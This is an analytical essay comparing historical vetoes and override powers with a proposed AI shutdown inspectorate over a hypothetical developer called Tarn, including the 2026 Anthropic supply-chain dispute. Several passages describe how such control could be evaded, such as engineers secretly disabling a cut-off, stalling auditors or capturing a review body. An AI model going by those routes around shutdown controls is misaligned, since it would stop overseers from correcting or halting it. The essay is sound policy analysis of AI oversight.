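A bill passed by the British Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents. William III refused several bills in the 1690s. On 11 March 1708 Queen Anne refused one that would have armed a militia in Scotland. A French fleet was sailing there with a rival claimant to her throne, and her ministers feared the militia might join him. No monarch has refused a bill since.

Anne's refusal was hardly an override, because her own ministers had advised it. Monarchs who disagreed with their ministers found it safer to stop a bill before Parliament voted on it. In 1801 George III made it known that he would never accept a law letting Catholics sit in Parliament, and his prime minister, William Pitt, resigned.

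George V came closer to refusing a bill against his ministers' advice. In 1913 opponents of self-government for Ireland urged him to veto the Home Rule bill. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, argued against a veto because monarchs had followed such advice for two centuries, and breaking with this tradition would make the Crown "the football of contending factions." The king signed the bill in September 1914.

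The monarch can still legally refuse assent to a bill, but today the power might be more useful to ministers. In 2019, when Parliament was passing a bill to delay Britain's departure from the European Union against the government's wishes, a few lawyers suggested that ministers could advise the Queen to refuse assent. Ministers did not try it, but success would have turned an old check on the government into a government veto over Parliament.

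### Canada's power to cancel provincial laws

Under the Constitution Act, 1867, Canada's federal cabinet can cancel ("disallow") any provincial law within a year of receiving it. It did this 112 times between 1867 and 1943, an average of about three times every two years.

Provinces resisted disallowance from early on. In the 1880s the federal cabinet repeatedly disallowed Manitoba's laws chartering new railways, because it had promised the Canadian Pacific Railway a monopoly in the region. Manitoba kept passing such laws. Although the federal government had won every legal contest, it gave up in 1888 and compensated the company.

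In 1937 and 1938 the federal cabinet disallowed Alberta laws meant to take control of the banks. Alberta argued that the power to disallow laws had lapsed, but the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1938 that it was still fully in force. The cabinet last used the power in 1943, against an Alberta ban on selling land to enemy aliens and to Hutterites, a religious community that farms communally.

Later governments had occasions to use the power of disallowance and declined. In 1977 Quebec passed a law that restricted the use of English, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau left opponents to challenge it in court. Judges could strike down an invalid law without the federal cabinet having to fight a province over it, and after 1982 they could also enforce a new charter of rights. In 1981 the Supreme Court observed that disallowance was still legally available but had in practice fallen into disuse.

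The lieutenant governor of a Canadian province, whom the federal government appoints to represent the Crown, can "reserve" a bill, leaving the federal cabinet to decide whether it becomes law. In 1961 Frank Bastedo, the lieutenant governor of Saskatchewan, revived this power by reserving a mining bill without consulting Ottawa. The cabinet was embarrassed and quickly approved the bill, and no lieutenant governor has reserved one since.

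The disallowance power remains in the text of Canada's constitution partly because the constitution is hard to amend. The Charlottetown Accord, a large package of amendments, would have repealed the power, but voters rejected the package in 1992 for other reasons.

### How a power lapses without repeal

The constitutional scholar Richard Albert uses disallowance as his main example in *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014). Albert argues that a constitutional provision loses its binding force through desuetude, or disuse, when political actors knowingly leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it. This in effect changes the constitution, although its text stays the same.

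A power may go unused because nothing has happened that would justify using it. Disuse in Albert's sense requires people to see an occasion for using the power, decide that it is no longer acceptable, and tell others so. Each such decision makes it harder for the next holder to use the power.

A veto can also be repudiated explicitly. Britain had the power to disallow Canada's federal laws but used it only once, in 1873. In 1930 a conference of the governments of Britain and its self-governing dominions agreed that Britain could no longer exercise it. This settled the question at once, whereas Canada's provinces had to infer from decades of federal restraint that their own laws were safe from disallowance.

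On Albert's account, Tarn's inspectorate would lose little of its power if fifteen years passed without an attack. It would lose much more if it found after each of three attacks that the trigger had been met and still left Tarn alone, especially if a minister praised its restraint. The inspectorate could limit the damage by publishing its reasons whenever it investigated and decided not to act. It would preserve the power if it explained that the evidence did not meet the legal test, but would come close to giving it up if it wrote that a shutdown would be disproportionate in a modern economy.

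His theory is less useful for predicting exactly when a power is lost. No court announces the loss, and somebody can always try to use the power again. Lawyers can most easily tell that a power has lapsed when an attempt to revive it fails.

### Australia in 1975

Australia's governor-general represents the monarch and normally acts on the prime minister's advice, but the constitution says ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General." For 74 years after the constitution took effect in 1901, no governor-general dismissed a prime minister, and many Australians assumed that none could.

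In October 1975 the opposition used its votes in the Australian Senate to delay the budget of Gough Whitlam's Labor government. Without the budget, the government would soon have run out of money. Whitlam refused to call a general election. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, on condition that Fraser get the budget passed and call an election. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon. The House of Representatives voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved Parliament before the Speaker could deliver the result to him.

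Kerr gave Whitlam no warning. He later said he had feared Whitlam would ask the Queen to dismiss him first, since a prime minister could have a governor-general replaced. Many of Kerr's critics object more to this secrecy than to the dismissal itself. If Tarn could have the chief inspector replaced within a day, the inspector would have the same reason to act without warning, and Tarn would lose the chance to point out a mistake. Protecting the inspector from sudden dismissal would also make a fair hearing more likely.

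The one precedent was at state level. In 1932 the governor of New South Wales, Sir Philip Game, dismissed Jack Lang, the premier who had tried to abolish the state's upper house without a referendum. Game acted because he thought Lang's government was breaking the law over its debts.

Voters supported both dismissals. Lang lost the election that followed, and in December 1975 Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House. The governor-general's override had let voters make the final decision within 32 days, which helps explain why the override stood.

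Kerr himself faced a strong backlash. Protesters followed him to public events, and many Labor politicians refused to attend functions with him. He left office early, in December 1977, and the next year he gave up an appointment as ambassador to UNESCO after a public outcry. He then spent several years abroad.

The dismissal hurt Kerr more than it hurt his office, which still has the power to dismiss a prime minister. The Senate can also still block a budget, although voters changed the rules for filling empty Senate seats in 1977. In 1999 voters rejected a republic that would have replaced the governor-general with a president. No governor-general has dismissed a prime minister in the 51 years since 1975, but no Senate has blocked a budget in the same way either. There may have been no second case because of how Kerr was treated, because politicians feared another dismissal, or both.

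### The Platt Amendment

The United States occupied Cuba after defeating Spain in 1898. In March 1901 Congress passed the Platt Amendment, which set the terms on which American troops would leave. Cuba had to grant the United States a right to intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty." It also had to provide land for naval bases. A Cuban convention accepted these terms by 16 votes to 11, knowing that the occupation would otherwise continue. A 1903 treaty repeated the terms so that Cuba could not remove them by amending its constitution.

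The condition for American intervention was so vague that Cubans on both sides of a dispute could try to invoke it. In August 1906 the Liberal party rebelled, accusing President Tomás Estrada Palma of rigging his re-election. Estrada Palma asked the United States for troops. When American envoys proposed a compromise instead, he and his ministers resigned and left Cuba without a government. The rebels also hoped for intervention because they expected a new election to follow. President Theodore Roosevelt reluctantly sent troops, and Americans governed the island until January 1909.

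American forces landed again in 1912, during an uprising by Black Cubans, and in 1917, after another disputed election. Some marines stayed until 1922. The amendment was meant to keep Cuban politics stable, but it also gave the losing side a reason to create disorder rather than accept defeat.

Cuba could not end the Platt Amendment alone. In September 1933 a revolutionary government under Ramón Grau San Martín declared it void. The United States sent warships but no troops and refused to recognise Grau, who lost power in January 1934. That May, the United States signed a treaty with his successor that abolished the right to intervene but kept the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised not to intervene in Latin America, and the United States could still put pressure on Cuba through the sugar trade.

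The United States' right to intervene in Cuba lasted 33 years. The United States gave it up once it had become an embarrassment and other means of influence were available, but kept the part it still wanted, the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. It still holds the base, although Cuba's government has demanded its return for decades.

### The Bonn powers in Bosnia

The closest current example of an outside override is in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Dayton agreement ended a war there in 1995 and left the country with a weak central government and two largely self-governing parts, the Serb-run Republika Srpska and a federation of Bosniaks and Croats. It also created a High Representative, a foreign diplomat with final authority to interpret the civilian side of the agreement.

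Two years later, Bosnia's leaders still could not agree on a common passport or flag. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations that supervises the agreement, met in Bonn. It welcomed the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions where local leaders failed to agree, and to act against officials who obstructed the peace. The UN Security Council endorsed this reading of the agreement. The High Representative's sponsors had greatly expanded the power by reinterpreting the agreement rather than amending it.

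High Representatives issued 895 such decisions between 1997 and the end of 2009:

| Year | Decisions | Year | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 | 2004 | 158 |
| 1998 | 29 | 2005 | 91 |
| 1999 | 90 | 2006 | 57 |
| 2000 | 86 | 2007 | 37 |
| 2001 | 54 | 2008 | 12 |
| 2002 | 153 | 2009 | 31 |
| 2003 | 96 | | |

The totals don't measure interference well because the decisions vary so much in importance. One chose the design of the banknotes, while 183 removed or suspended officials. More than half of the decisions in the peak year, 2004, concerned people indicted for war crimes.

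At first, officials obeyed quickly. In March 1998 the High Representative removed the Croat mayor of Stolac for blocking the return of Bosniak refugees. The mayor protested but resigned immediately, and his party named a successor the next day.

The sponsors were the main cause of the decline after 2005. In June 2006 the council announced it would close the office within a year. It abandoned that deadline eight months later because the country was too unstable, but the High Representatives had already become more cautious. *Decisions of the High Representative*, the list kept by the Office of the High Representative (OHR), has no entries between August 2014, when the office lifted some old bans on politicians, and 23 July 2021. BiH Dayton Project's *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022), a brief against the office, claims that no High Representative had issued a decree since 2011. The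 July 2021 decision on the office's list contradicts this, but the power had clearly gone largely unused for most of a decade.

Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, became High Representative in August 2021 and revived the power. The list has 22 decisions and orders from his term, not counting notices and a correction. The latest, from 17 July 2025, changed the law on financing state institutions. According to Mondo's *CEC receives funds from the Central Bank of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, he later published an official interpretation of that decision to free money for new election technology. The date of the last use therefore depends on whether the interpretation counts as a use.

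### Who becomes responsible

Critics of the Bonn powers argue that local politicians have no reason to compromise if a foreigner will settle the matter for them. A Bosniak leader can refuse a deal and hope that the High Representative will impose a better one, while a Serb leader can refuse it and blame the High Representative for the result. Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member of Bosnia's three-person presidency, said when she took office again after the October 2026 election that imposed decisions had caused disorder and weakened elected institutions, according to 24 Chasa's *Новите членове на Президентството на Босна и Херцеговина встъпиха в длъжност*. Her party clashed with Schmidt more often than any other, but Wolfgang Petritsch, who was High Representative from 1999 to 2002, also questions the office, according to Ferstl's *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?* (2026).

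Defenders reverse the argument. Tanja Topić, who heads a German foundation's office in Republika Srpska's largest city, told European Western Balkans that Bosnia's leaders had shown they needed a guardian, because the country moved backwards when decisions were left to them (*What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?*, 2026).

The years after frequent intervention stopped offer a rough test of the critics' case. If those interventions had been the main obstacle to compromise, local leaders should then have started reaching agreements. In 2008 the council set five objectives and two conditions for closing the office. In late 2026 the High Representative reported to the Security Council that there had been no progress on them, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. This counts against the simple form of the critics' case but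 doesn't refute it, because the power still existed and politicians could go on hoping that someone would use it. The office also has an interest in reporting that its work is unfinished.

Conditions for ending a power can also backfire. Republika Srpska's leaders want the office closed, but they oppose the reforms that would close it because those reforms would also strengthen the central government. If Tarn's inspectorate were to lose its power once Tarn met certain safety standards, the drafters would need to check that Tarn was willing and able to meet them.

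### Defiance by Republika Srpska

In June 2023 Republika Srpska's assembly passed two laws, one against applying the decisions of Bosnia's Constitutional Court and one to stop the official publication of the High Representative's decisions. On 1 July the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, blocked both laws and amended the criminal code to make disobeying his decisions a crime. Milorad Dodik, Republika Srpska's president, signed the laws anyway.

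The High Representative has no police force. Bosnian prosecutors brought the case and a Bosnian court convicted Dodik. In August 2025 the authorities removed him from the presidency and temporarily barred him from politics, according to the Associated Press's *International envoy for Bosnia who clashed with Serb leader to step down* (2026). The override worked, but it depended on local institutions willing to carry it out and took two years, whereas the mayor of Stolac had been removed in a day.

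European Western Balkans reports that Dodik also lobbied to have Schmidt expelled and the office closed, in order to annul Schmidt's decisions, including the change to the criminal code. Dodik could not close the office himself, so he needed to persuade the governments behind it, much as Tarn's lobbyists would need to persuade a parliament.

Republika Srpska's leaders also deny that the power is lawful. *Governing imposed decisions without legal basis*, from Republika Srpska's own news agency, SRNA, sets out their position. It quotes Keith Self, the Republican chairman of a US House subcommittee, who called the Bonn powers "unchecked authority" in December 2025. In its statement on Schmidt's departure, the OHR (2026) replied that no court had revoked any of his decisions. That is a limited defence, because High Representatives have forbidden legal challenges to their decisions.

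### The office in late 2026

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, which his office called a personal decision. According to Watson's *Nur Übergangsnachfolger für Bosnien-Beauftragten Schmidt*, he left under American pressure. Watson cites media reports that he had objected to a rushed transfer of state land to Trump-linked investors who wanted to build a gas pipeline. If those reports are right, a sponsor of the office pushed out its holder over a business deal that had little to do with keeping the peace.

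The council's Steering Board, which appoints High Representatives, then could not agree on a successor. On 30 June it made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative and set a 14 July deadline for a permanent choice. According to Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*, European members rejected Antonio Zanardi Landi, an Italian diplomat proposed by Washington and Rome, and Washington would not support René Troccaz, the French and German candidate. The dispute is partly about the power itself. Watson reports that the Trump administration wants to reduce the office's role considerably, while Katić, in *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika*, reports that French, German and British ministers visited to show that they want to keep the office and its Bonn powers.

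Russia says that only someone approved by the UN Security Council can be High Representative, that the Dayton agreement does not provide for an "acting" one, and that the Bonn powers were never lawful, according to Topky's *Rusko spochybňuje nového predstaviteľa v Bosne*. Crishock maintains that he has these powers. OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026) records that the Steering Board instructed him to take all necessary measures if anyone tried to undermine past decisions.

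The board's members still had not reached an agreement at their meeting in early December. N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reports that Crishock said he would stay until they did. When a reporter asked about the Republika Srpska assembly's demand that foreign judges leave the Constitutional Court, he answered that the constitution set the court's composition and that anyone who disliked it should propose an amendment. He announced no new decision. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that Christopher Geidt, a member of the House of Lords, proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline.

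The power is still intact in law, and 29 years after Bonn nobody in Bosnia has been able to repeal it. It is vulnerable because a small group of foreign governments appoints its holder. An inspectorate could be vulnerable in the same way if several governments had to approve its head, as some treaty designs would require. Tarn would then need only one friendly government on the appointing board to keep the post empty or in the hands of a caretaker.

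### Does rare use preserve a power or destroy it?

A common view is that a holder who seldom uses a veto keeps it, because every use makes enemies. The cases of Manitoba's railways and the Platt Amendment support this. In both, the holder won each confrontation, but resentment built up until the power was no longer worth keeping. Australia also supports it, since a power that nobody had used for 74 years took effect within an afternoon.

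The opposite view is that a power disappears unless its holder exercises it. The royal veto supports this view, and Bosnia does to some extent, since defiance there was much stronger after the quiet decade than before it. But Bosnia had also changed in other ways. The EU-led peacekeeping force had shrunk from 6,300 soldiers in 2004 to about 2,000 by 2009, and the sponsors had spent years promising to close the office. Dodik might have defied the High Representative even if the decrees had never stopped.

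How often a power was used does little to explain whether it lasted. Canada's cabinet lost the power of disallowance despite using it often, and Australia's governors-general kept the power of dismissal even though none of them used it before 1975. Albert's distinction between an unused power and a repudiated one explains more. George V and Pierre Trudeau each had a real occasion to act and were urged to do so, but declined in a way that strengthened the rule against acting. By contrast, no Australian governor-general before 1975 had faced a government that was about to run out of money and would not call an election.

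The number of years a power went unused is therefore poor evidence unless one knows how often occasions to use it arose. If an occasion has a 2 percent chance of arising each year, the chance of none in 74 years is 0.98⁷⁴, or about 22 percent, so the power's disuse before 1975 needs no special explanation. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance of none falls to about 0.04 percent, and such long disuse would suggest that holders were letting occasions pass. Nobody knows the true rate for dismissals, but an incident register would supply it for an AI inspectorate.

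Holders also stop using a veto when they have an easier way to get what they want. Canada's courts took over much of the work of disallowance, and the United States could influence Cuba through trade. If Tarn always slowed its model down after a private phone call from the inspectorate, the inspectorate might never issue an order. It would then find out whether its orders still worked only when Tarn stopped taking the calls.

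### From governments to a company's machines

Five famous cases cannot show how often outside powers fail. But in none of them did the government subject to the power remove it on its own. The power lapsed or ended when its holder, or the holder's sponsors, no longer thought it worth defending. For a company, these cases suggest paying less attention to how hard the power is to remove legally, and more to the people on the inspectorate's side and what Tarn can offer them.

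Using the power against Tarn would probably be less politically damaging, because nobody elected Tarn. Asquith could tell the king that a veto would defy an elected Parliament, and Whitlam's supporters could say that Kerr had removed a government with a majority in the House. Tarn's best argument would be the inconvenience to its customers, which will carry more weight as stopping AI becomes more disruptive.

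Vetoes over governments differ most from AI shutdown powers in how a stop is carried out. Kerr needed a letter and officials who accepted it, and when Canada's cabinet disallowed a law, judges and police treated it as void. A model keeps running until somebody turns it off. Tarn's engineers could secretly disable a cut-off, but Alberta could not secretly keep a disallowed law in force.

Unlike legal authority, shutdown machinery also decays without maintenance. Section 64 of Australia's constitution needed no maintenance between 1901 and 1975, but a termination command written for one generation of servers may not work on the next. Drills would catch such faults, but Tarn will have agreed to every drill, so they are little evidence of whether the inspectorate would give the order over Tarn's objections.

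## When the holder misuses the power or fails to use it

A successful drill proves that Tarn's cut-off works, but not that the inspectorate will use it wisely. Officials might switch off a model because its developer has annoyed them, or leave a dangerous one running because too many people depend on it. Safeguards against one of these failures often make the other more likely.

### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

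The best-documented recent dispute over misuse concerns the government's power over what it buys. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses," but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and issued the formal determination four days later.

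Governments usually reserve the "supply chain risk" label for companies from unfriendly countries. As RTÉ explains, the label kept Claude out of the Pentagon and made defence contractors certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their work for the department. The government relied on two statutes, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

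In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban and one of the designations on 26 March. Chambers reports that she thought Anthropic was likely to win on its claims that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company due process, and exceeded the statute's limits. On 27 August she ruled for the company outright. She attributed the government's actions to "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic," according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

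MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, because Anthropic had trained the model with restrictions that prevented it from doing tasks government users requested. He thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's opinions on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company openly building safety limits into its product.

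The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand, but the courts disagree about the government's motive. The Pentagon is right that an army needs to know what its software won't do. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to make contractors certify that they don't use this one. Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. They argue that Hegseth announced his decision first and gave reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November.

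Anthropic lost government business because of the designation, but its other customers kept Claude. If the government had held a shutdown power, Hegseth could have threatened to switch Claude off for everyone, and Anthropic would have found it much harder to hold to its two limits.

The wording of the law also mattered. The D.C. Circuit read "supply-chain risk" to include restrictions a supplier had stated openly, and a court might read a power to stop models that "threaten national security" just as broadly. The AI Kill Switch Act is safer in this respect, because a model that refuses a task as its developer intended does not meet any of the bill's definitions of an incident. But even with a narrow shutdown law, officials could still use a broader law instead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone who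 relied on Anthropic. Congress could limit this by barring officials from using procurement or export law to impose what amounts to a general shutdown.

### Foreign users and a single office

Users abroad have even less protection than the developer. They cannot vote out the official who cuts them off. When the June 2026 directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, its foreign customers lost access too. NEPIC warns that hosting a model in Britain would not prevent this. It also quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits without compensating customers for their losses. A hospital in Leeds could therefore lose its dispatch system because of a dispute in Washington and have no claim against anyone.

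As with chip licences that need a foreign signature, a holder could also exploit this dependence just by threatening a shutdown during an unrelated dispute. The dependent country could protect itself by keeping a second supplier in a different jurisdiction, but that costs money every year and the threat may never come.

Many customers can switch to a rival's model if the inspectorate stops only Tarn's, but they can't if one office has power over every leading model and stops them all together. Small companies are especially exposed because many depend on the same few models, according to a security executive quoted in ITPro. With one office in control, a single forged order could also stop an entire industry, the kind of weakness that helped defeat the 2010 "internet kill switch," according to Reason.

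The office could also favour one developer over another. It might investigate Tarn promptly after every complaint but take months over complaints about Tarn's main competitor. Even if each decision looked defensible, customers would drift towards the competitor. Parliament could require a separate finding for each developer, publish how long each investigation took, and demand a quorum for any order covering more than one company.

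### Who decides, on what evidence, and what stops

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. A panel of experts in California has since offered partial answers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Independent auditors licensed by the state would test models.

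The condition that a company must first refuse lets the developer, which knows its own model better than outsiders do, act first, but it also gives Tarn an easy way to delay. Tarn would promise a fix by Friday and then ask for more time, without ever refusing. The law would need to set a deadline, perhaps a few hours for an active attack, and treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

People who want a shutdown power disagree about who should hold it. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, Mike Litvinenko, who runs a technology company, favours a public body with technical staff, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, a marketing executive, thinks governments alone are unsuitable and wants an independent international authority. Neither explains how the holder would stay independent of the governments that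 paid for it.

What an override power covers, who may use it and how much evidence they need are easier to decide together. An official who can only cut an agent off from outside networks for two days needs less evidence than one who can switch off Tarn's model for every customer, and could do less damage out of spite. The law could therefore let a duty inspector order the two-day measure on reasonable suspicion, but require stronger evidence and the agreement of several officials for a full shutdown.

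### When a stop is worth its cost

Even an honest inspectorate might never order that full shutdown. Suppose it thinks that Tarn's model, if left running, will cause a disaster with probability *p*. The disaster would cost *L*, and a needless stop would cost *C* in cancelled operations, lost sales and idle staff. Leaving the model on has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping it wastes *C* if no disaster was coming, so the expected waste is (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is the better choice when

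*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

This calculation counts the cost of a stop only when the stop was needless. A stop that prevents a disaster also closes services, though, and if it costs the same *C*, the threshold becomes *C*/*L*. For a disaster that would cost $100 billion, the two versions give these results:

| Cost of a stop | Threshold if only needless stops count | Threshold if every stop counts |
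|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.0% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 9.1% | 10% |
| $25 billion | 20.0% | 25% |
| $50 billion | 33.3% | 50% |

Suppose Tarn's logs suggest a 10 percent chance of disaster. Under the first version, that justifies a shutdown if a needless one would cost less than about $11 billion. If that cost starts at $1 billion and grows by half each year as more hospitals and banks adopt the model, it passes $11 billion after six years. The same evidence then no longer justifies a shutdown, even though parliament has repealed nothing and the inspectorate has made no mistake. This differs from disuse, because even an inspectorate that carefully reconsidered every case would leave the model on.

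Tarn can cause this just by selling its product. It could speed this up by offering hospitals free dispatch software and then withdrawing the older versions they might have gone back to. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, so the harm from an abrupt stop could spread well beyond Tarn's customers.

The threshold rises only if the cost of a stop (*C*) grows faster than the possible loss from a disaster (*L*). A model that does more work may also be able to do more harm. If a stop would cost $50 billion but the possible loss had grown to $5 trillion, the threshold would return to about 1 percent.

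The rule leaves out the chance that a stop fails, for example because copies are running elsewhere. If a stop has only an even chance of preventing the disaster, the threshold in the $50 billion case rises from 33 to 50 percent, counting only the cost of needless stops. The rule also leaves out the possibility that an inspectorate may ignore the losses a stop causes abroad. If foreigners would bear $49 billion of that $50 billion, an official who counted only domestic losses would stop the model at a 1 percent risk.

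Officials also consider their own careers. If a needless shutdown and a disaster would each end the chief inspector's career, her personal threshold for ordering a shutdown is a 50 percent chance of disaster, whatever the stakes for everyone else. If she thinks she could blame half of all disasters on Tarn, the threshold rises to 67 percent. Because needless shutdowns are more visible than useful ones, she will probably be even more reluctant to order one.

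*p* is usually the most uncertain quantity, because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate it. Two competent engineers might read the same logs and estimate it at 2 percent and 30 percent. The rule also treats the decision as final, although the inspectorate could often pause the model for a few hours and look for better evidence.

### Narrower and shorter stops

The AI Kill Switch Act already calls for graduated measures, and the rule shows why they are useful. Suppose the inspectorate could block Tarn's model from opening outside network connections while hospitals went on using it to dispatch ambulances. If the block would waste only $2 billion when it wasn't needed and would prevent 80 percent of the expected harm, it would be worth imposing once the risk reached about 2.4 percent. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot similarly argues in TechRadar that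 switching everything off to stop one agent can do more damage than the agent. He wants organisations to know which passwords and network paths each agent can reach, so that they can revoke access to one system without affecting the rest.

But having a narrow measure makes a full shutdown harder to justify. In this example, the full stop would risk wasting another $48 billion to prevent the remaining 20 percent of the harm, which is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 71 percent. That threshold is right if the narrow measure prevents 80 percent of the harm, but the 80 percent estimate would probably come from Tarn. Tarn could also insist that the inspectorate try every milder step first. The statute should let the inspectorate begin with whichever measure fits the evidence.

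Automatic expiry limits how long a bad order can last. If every order lapsed after 30 days unless the inspectorate renewed it, officials would have to justify it again using what they had learned since. But Tarn could withhold its logs for 30 days and then point out that the inspectorate had found nothing new. Parliament could prevent this by pausing the 30-day period while Tarn withheld evidence. Expiry does little against an official acting in bad faith, who can renew an order as easily as issue one.

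### Review and compensation

The courts took 27 days from Hegseth's announcement to freeze one designation of Anthropic, and nearly seven months from the formal determination to uphold the other. Hospitals could not wait that long to get a dispatch system back. A special court could rule on a shutdown within, say, three days, while the model stays off.

Quick review favours whichever side has its evidence ready. Tarn's lawyers would arrive with hospital statements about delayed ambulances while the inspectors were still collecting logs. A judge who saw certain harm from the stop and only possible harm from the model might well suspend the order. Parliament could let the judge restore only the ambulance service and keep the rest of the model off.

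Fast court review also cannot make up for a vague statute. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and given the company a chance to contest it. If the legal test is broad enough to cover almost any dispute, courts that review orders within three days would mainly approve bad orders sooner.

Compensation would help people hurt by a wrongful stop, since contracts like Anthropic's leave customers to bear their own losses. The money could come from a fund paid for by a levy on all developers, so that the threat of damages did not make the inspectorate too cautious. The fund could exclude losses that a reasonable backup would have prevented, so that hospitals would still prepare for a stop.

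Compensating Tarn as well is more difficult. If it could recover all its lost revenue, its lobbyists could threaten the government with a claim for billions whenever the inspectorate considered a stop. But if it could recover nothing, an official with a grudge could ruin it at no cost to the government. A reasonable compromise would be to compensate customers for any stop a court found unlawful, but Tarn only for a stop ordered in bad faith.

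### Drills and backup systems

California's panel would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Regular drills would also show the inspectorate how much disruption a stop causes, and customers who had been through one would be more likely to prepare for the next. Tarn would try to influence the timetable, and a drill on spare servers at three on a Sunday morning would reveal very little. But if a Monday drill delayed an ambulance, the drills might end for good. Small unannounced drills on a few percent of the servers would reveal more without that risk, though they would not test whether the whole model could be stopped at once.

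Backup systems address growing dependence most directly because they lower *C*, the cost of a needless stop. If they reduced *C* from $50 billion to $10 billion, the threshold would fall from 33 to 9 percent. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an AI agent in real time. Kiteworks has products to sell, and the survey was about stopping agents, not working without them, but organisations that have never tested a stop have probably not rehearsed working without AI agents either.

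Tarn could weaken this safeguard by selling the backup itself. If the backup were an older version of Tarn's model on the same servers, one order might switch off both. A rival's model would be better, unless the same office stopped that too. Some hospitals might keep enough trained dispatchers to manage without any model. But good backups would also make it easier for an official to punish Tarn, because fewer hospitals would be angry about a shutdown.

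### Separate bodies and independent evidence

An agency that has stopped a model may keep it off to avoid admitting a mistake. A second body with no earlier decision to defend could judge more fairly whether to restart it. But Tarn would then need to capture only the second body, which could cancel every stop the first one ordered. To make this harder, the law could require the second body to publish its evidence that the fault was gone, and let the first body stop the model again if new evidence appeared. In the United States, the two bodies might not be independent in practice, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the heads of both.

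Independent evidence protects against both misuse and inaction because it can expose a baseless order or an inspectorate that ignores a real danger. The former officials' brief in the Anthropic case sensibly lists what a legitimate supply-chain finding requires before the government acts: a specific threat, an assessment of the consequences, consideration of alternatives, and written reasons. A shutdown law could adopt the same list, shortened for emergencies.

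It is hard to find people who have access to the evidence but do not depend on Tarn. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. The California panel therefore asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself. It also recommended protecting contractors and former employees who report problems, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

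If an order were valid only with an auditor's finding, Tarn could block it by delaying the auditor's access. The inspectorate should be able to order a short stop on its own evidence and need an auditor's report only to extend it. The law could also treat a refusal to give the auditor access as grounds for an extension.

### Correcting a power that the developer cannot remove

Even with all these safeguards, a power that can't be removed also can't be corrected. Its drafters may choose the wrong trigger, the technology may change, or the holder may turn out to be incompetent. The better the drafters have protected the power, the longer the problem will last.

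The usual reply is that only the developer needs to be unable to remove an override power. Parliament can change a speed limit even though a driver cannot cancel it. In the same way, parliament could remain free to amend the inspectorate's power in public even if Tarn could not remove it.

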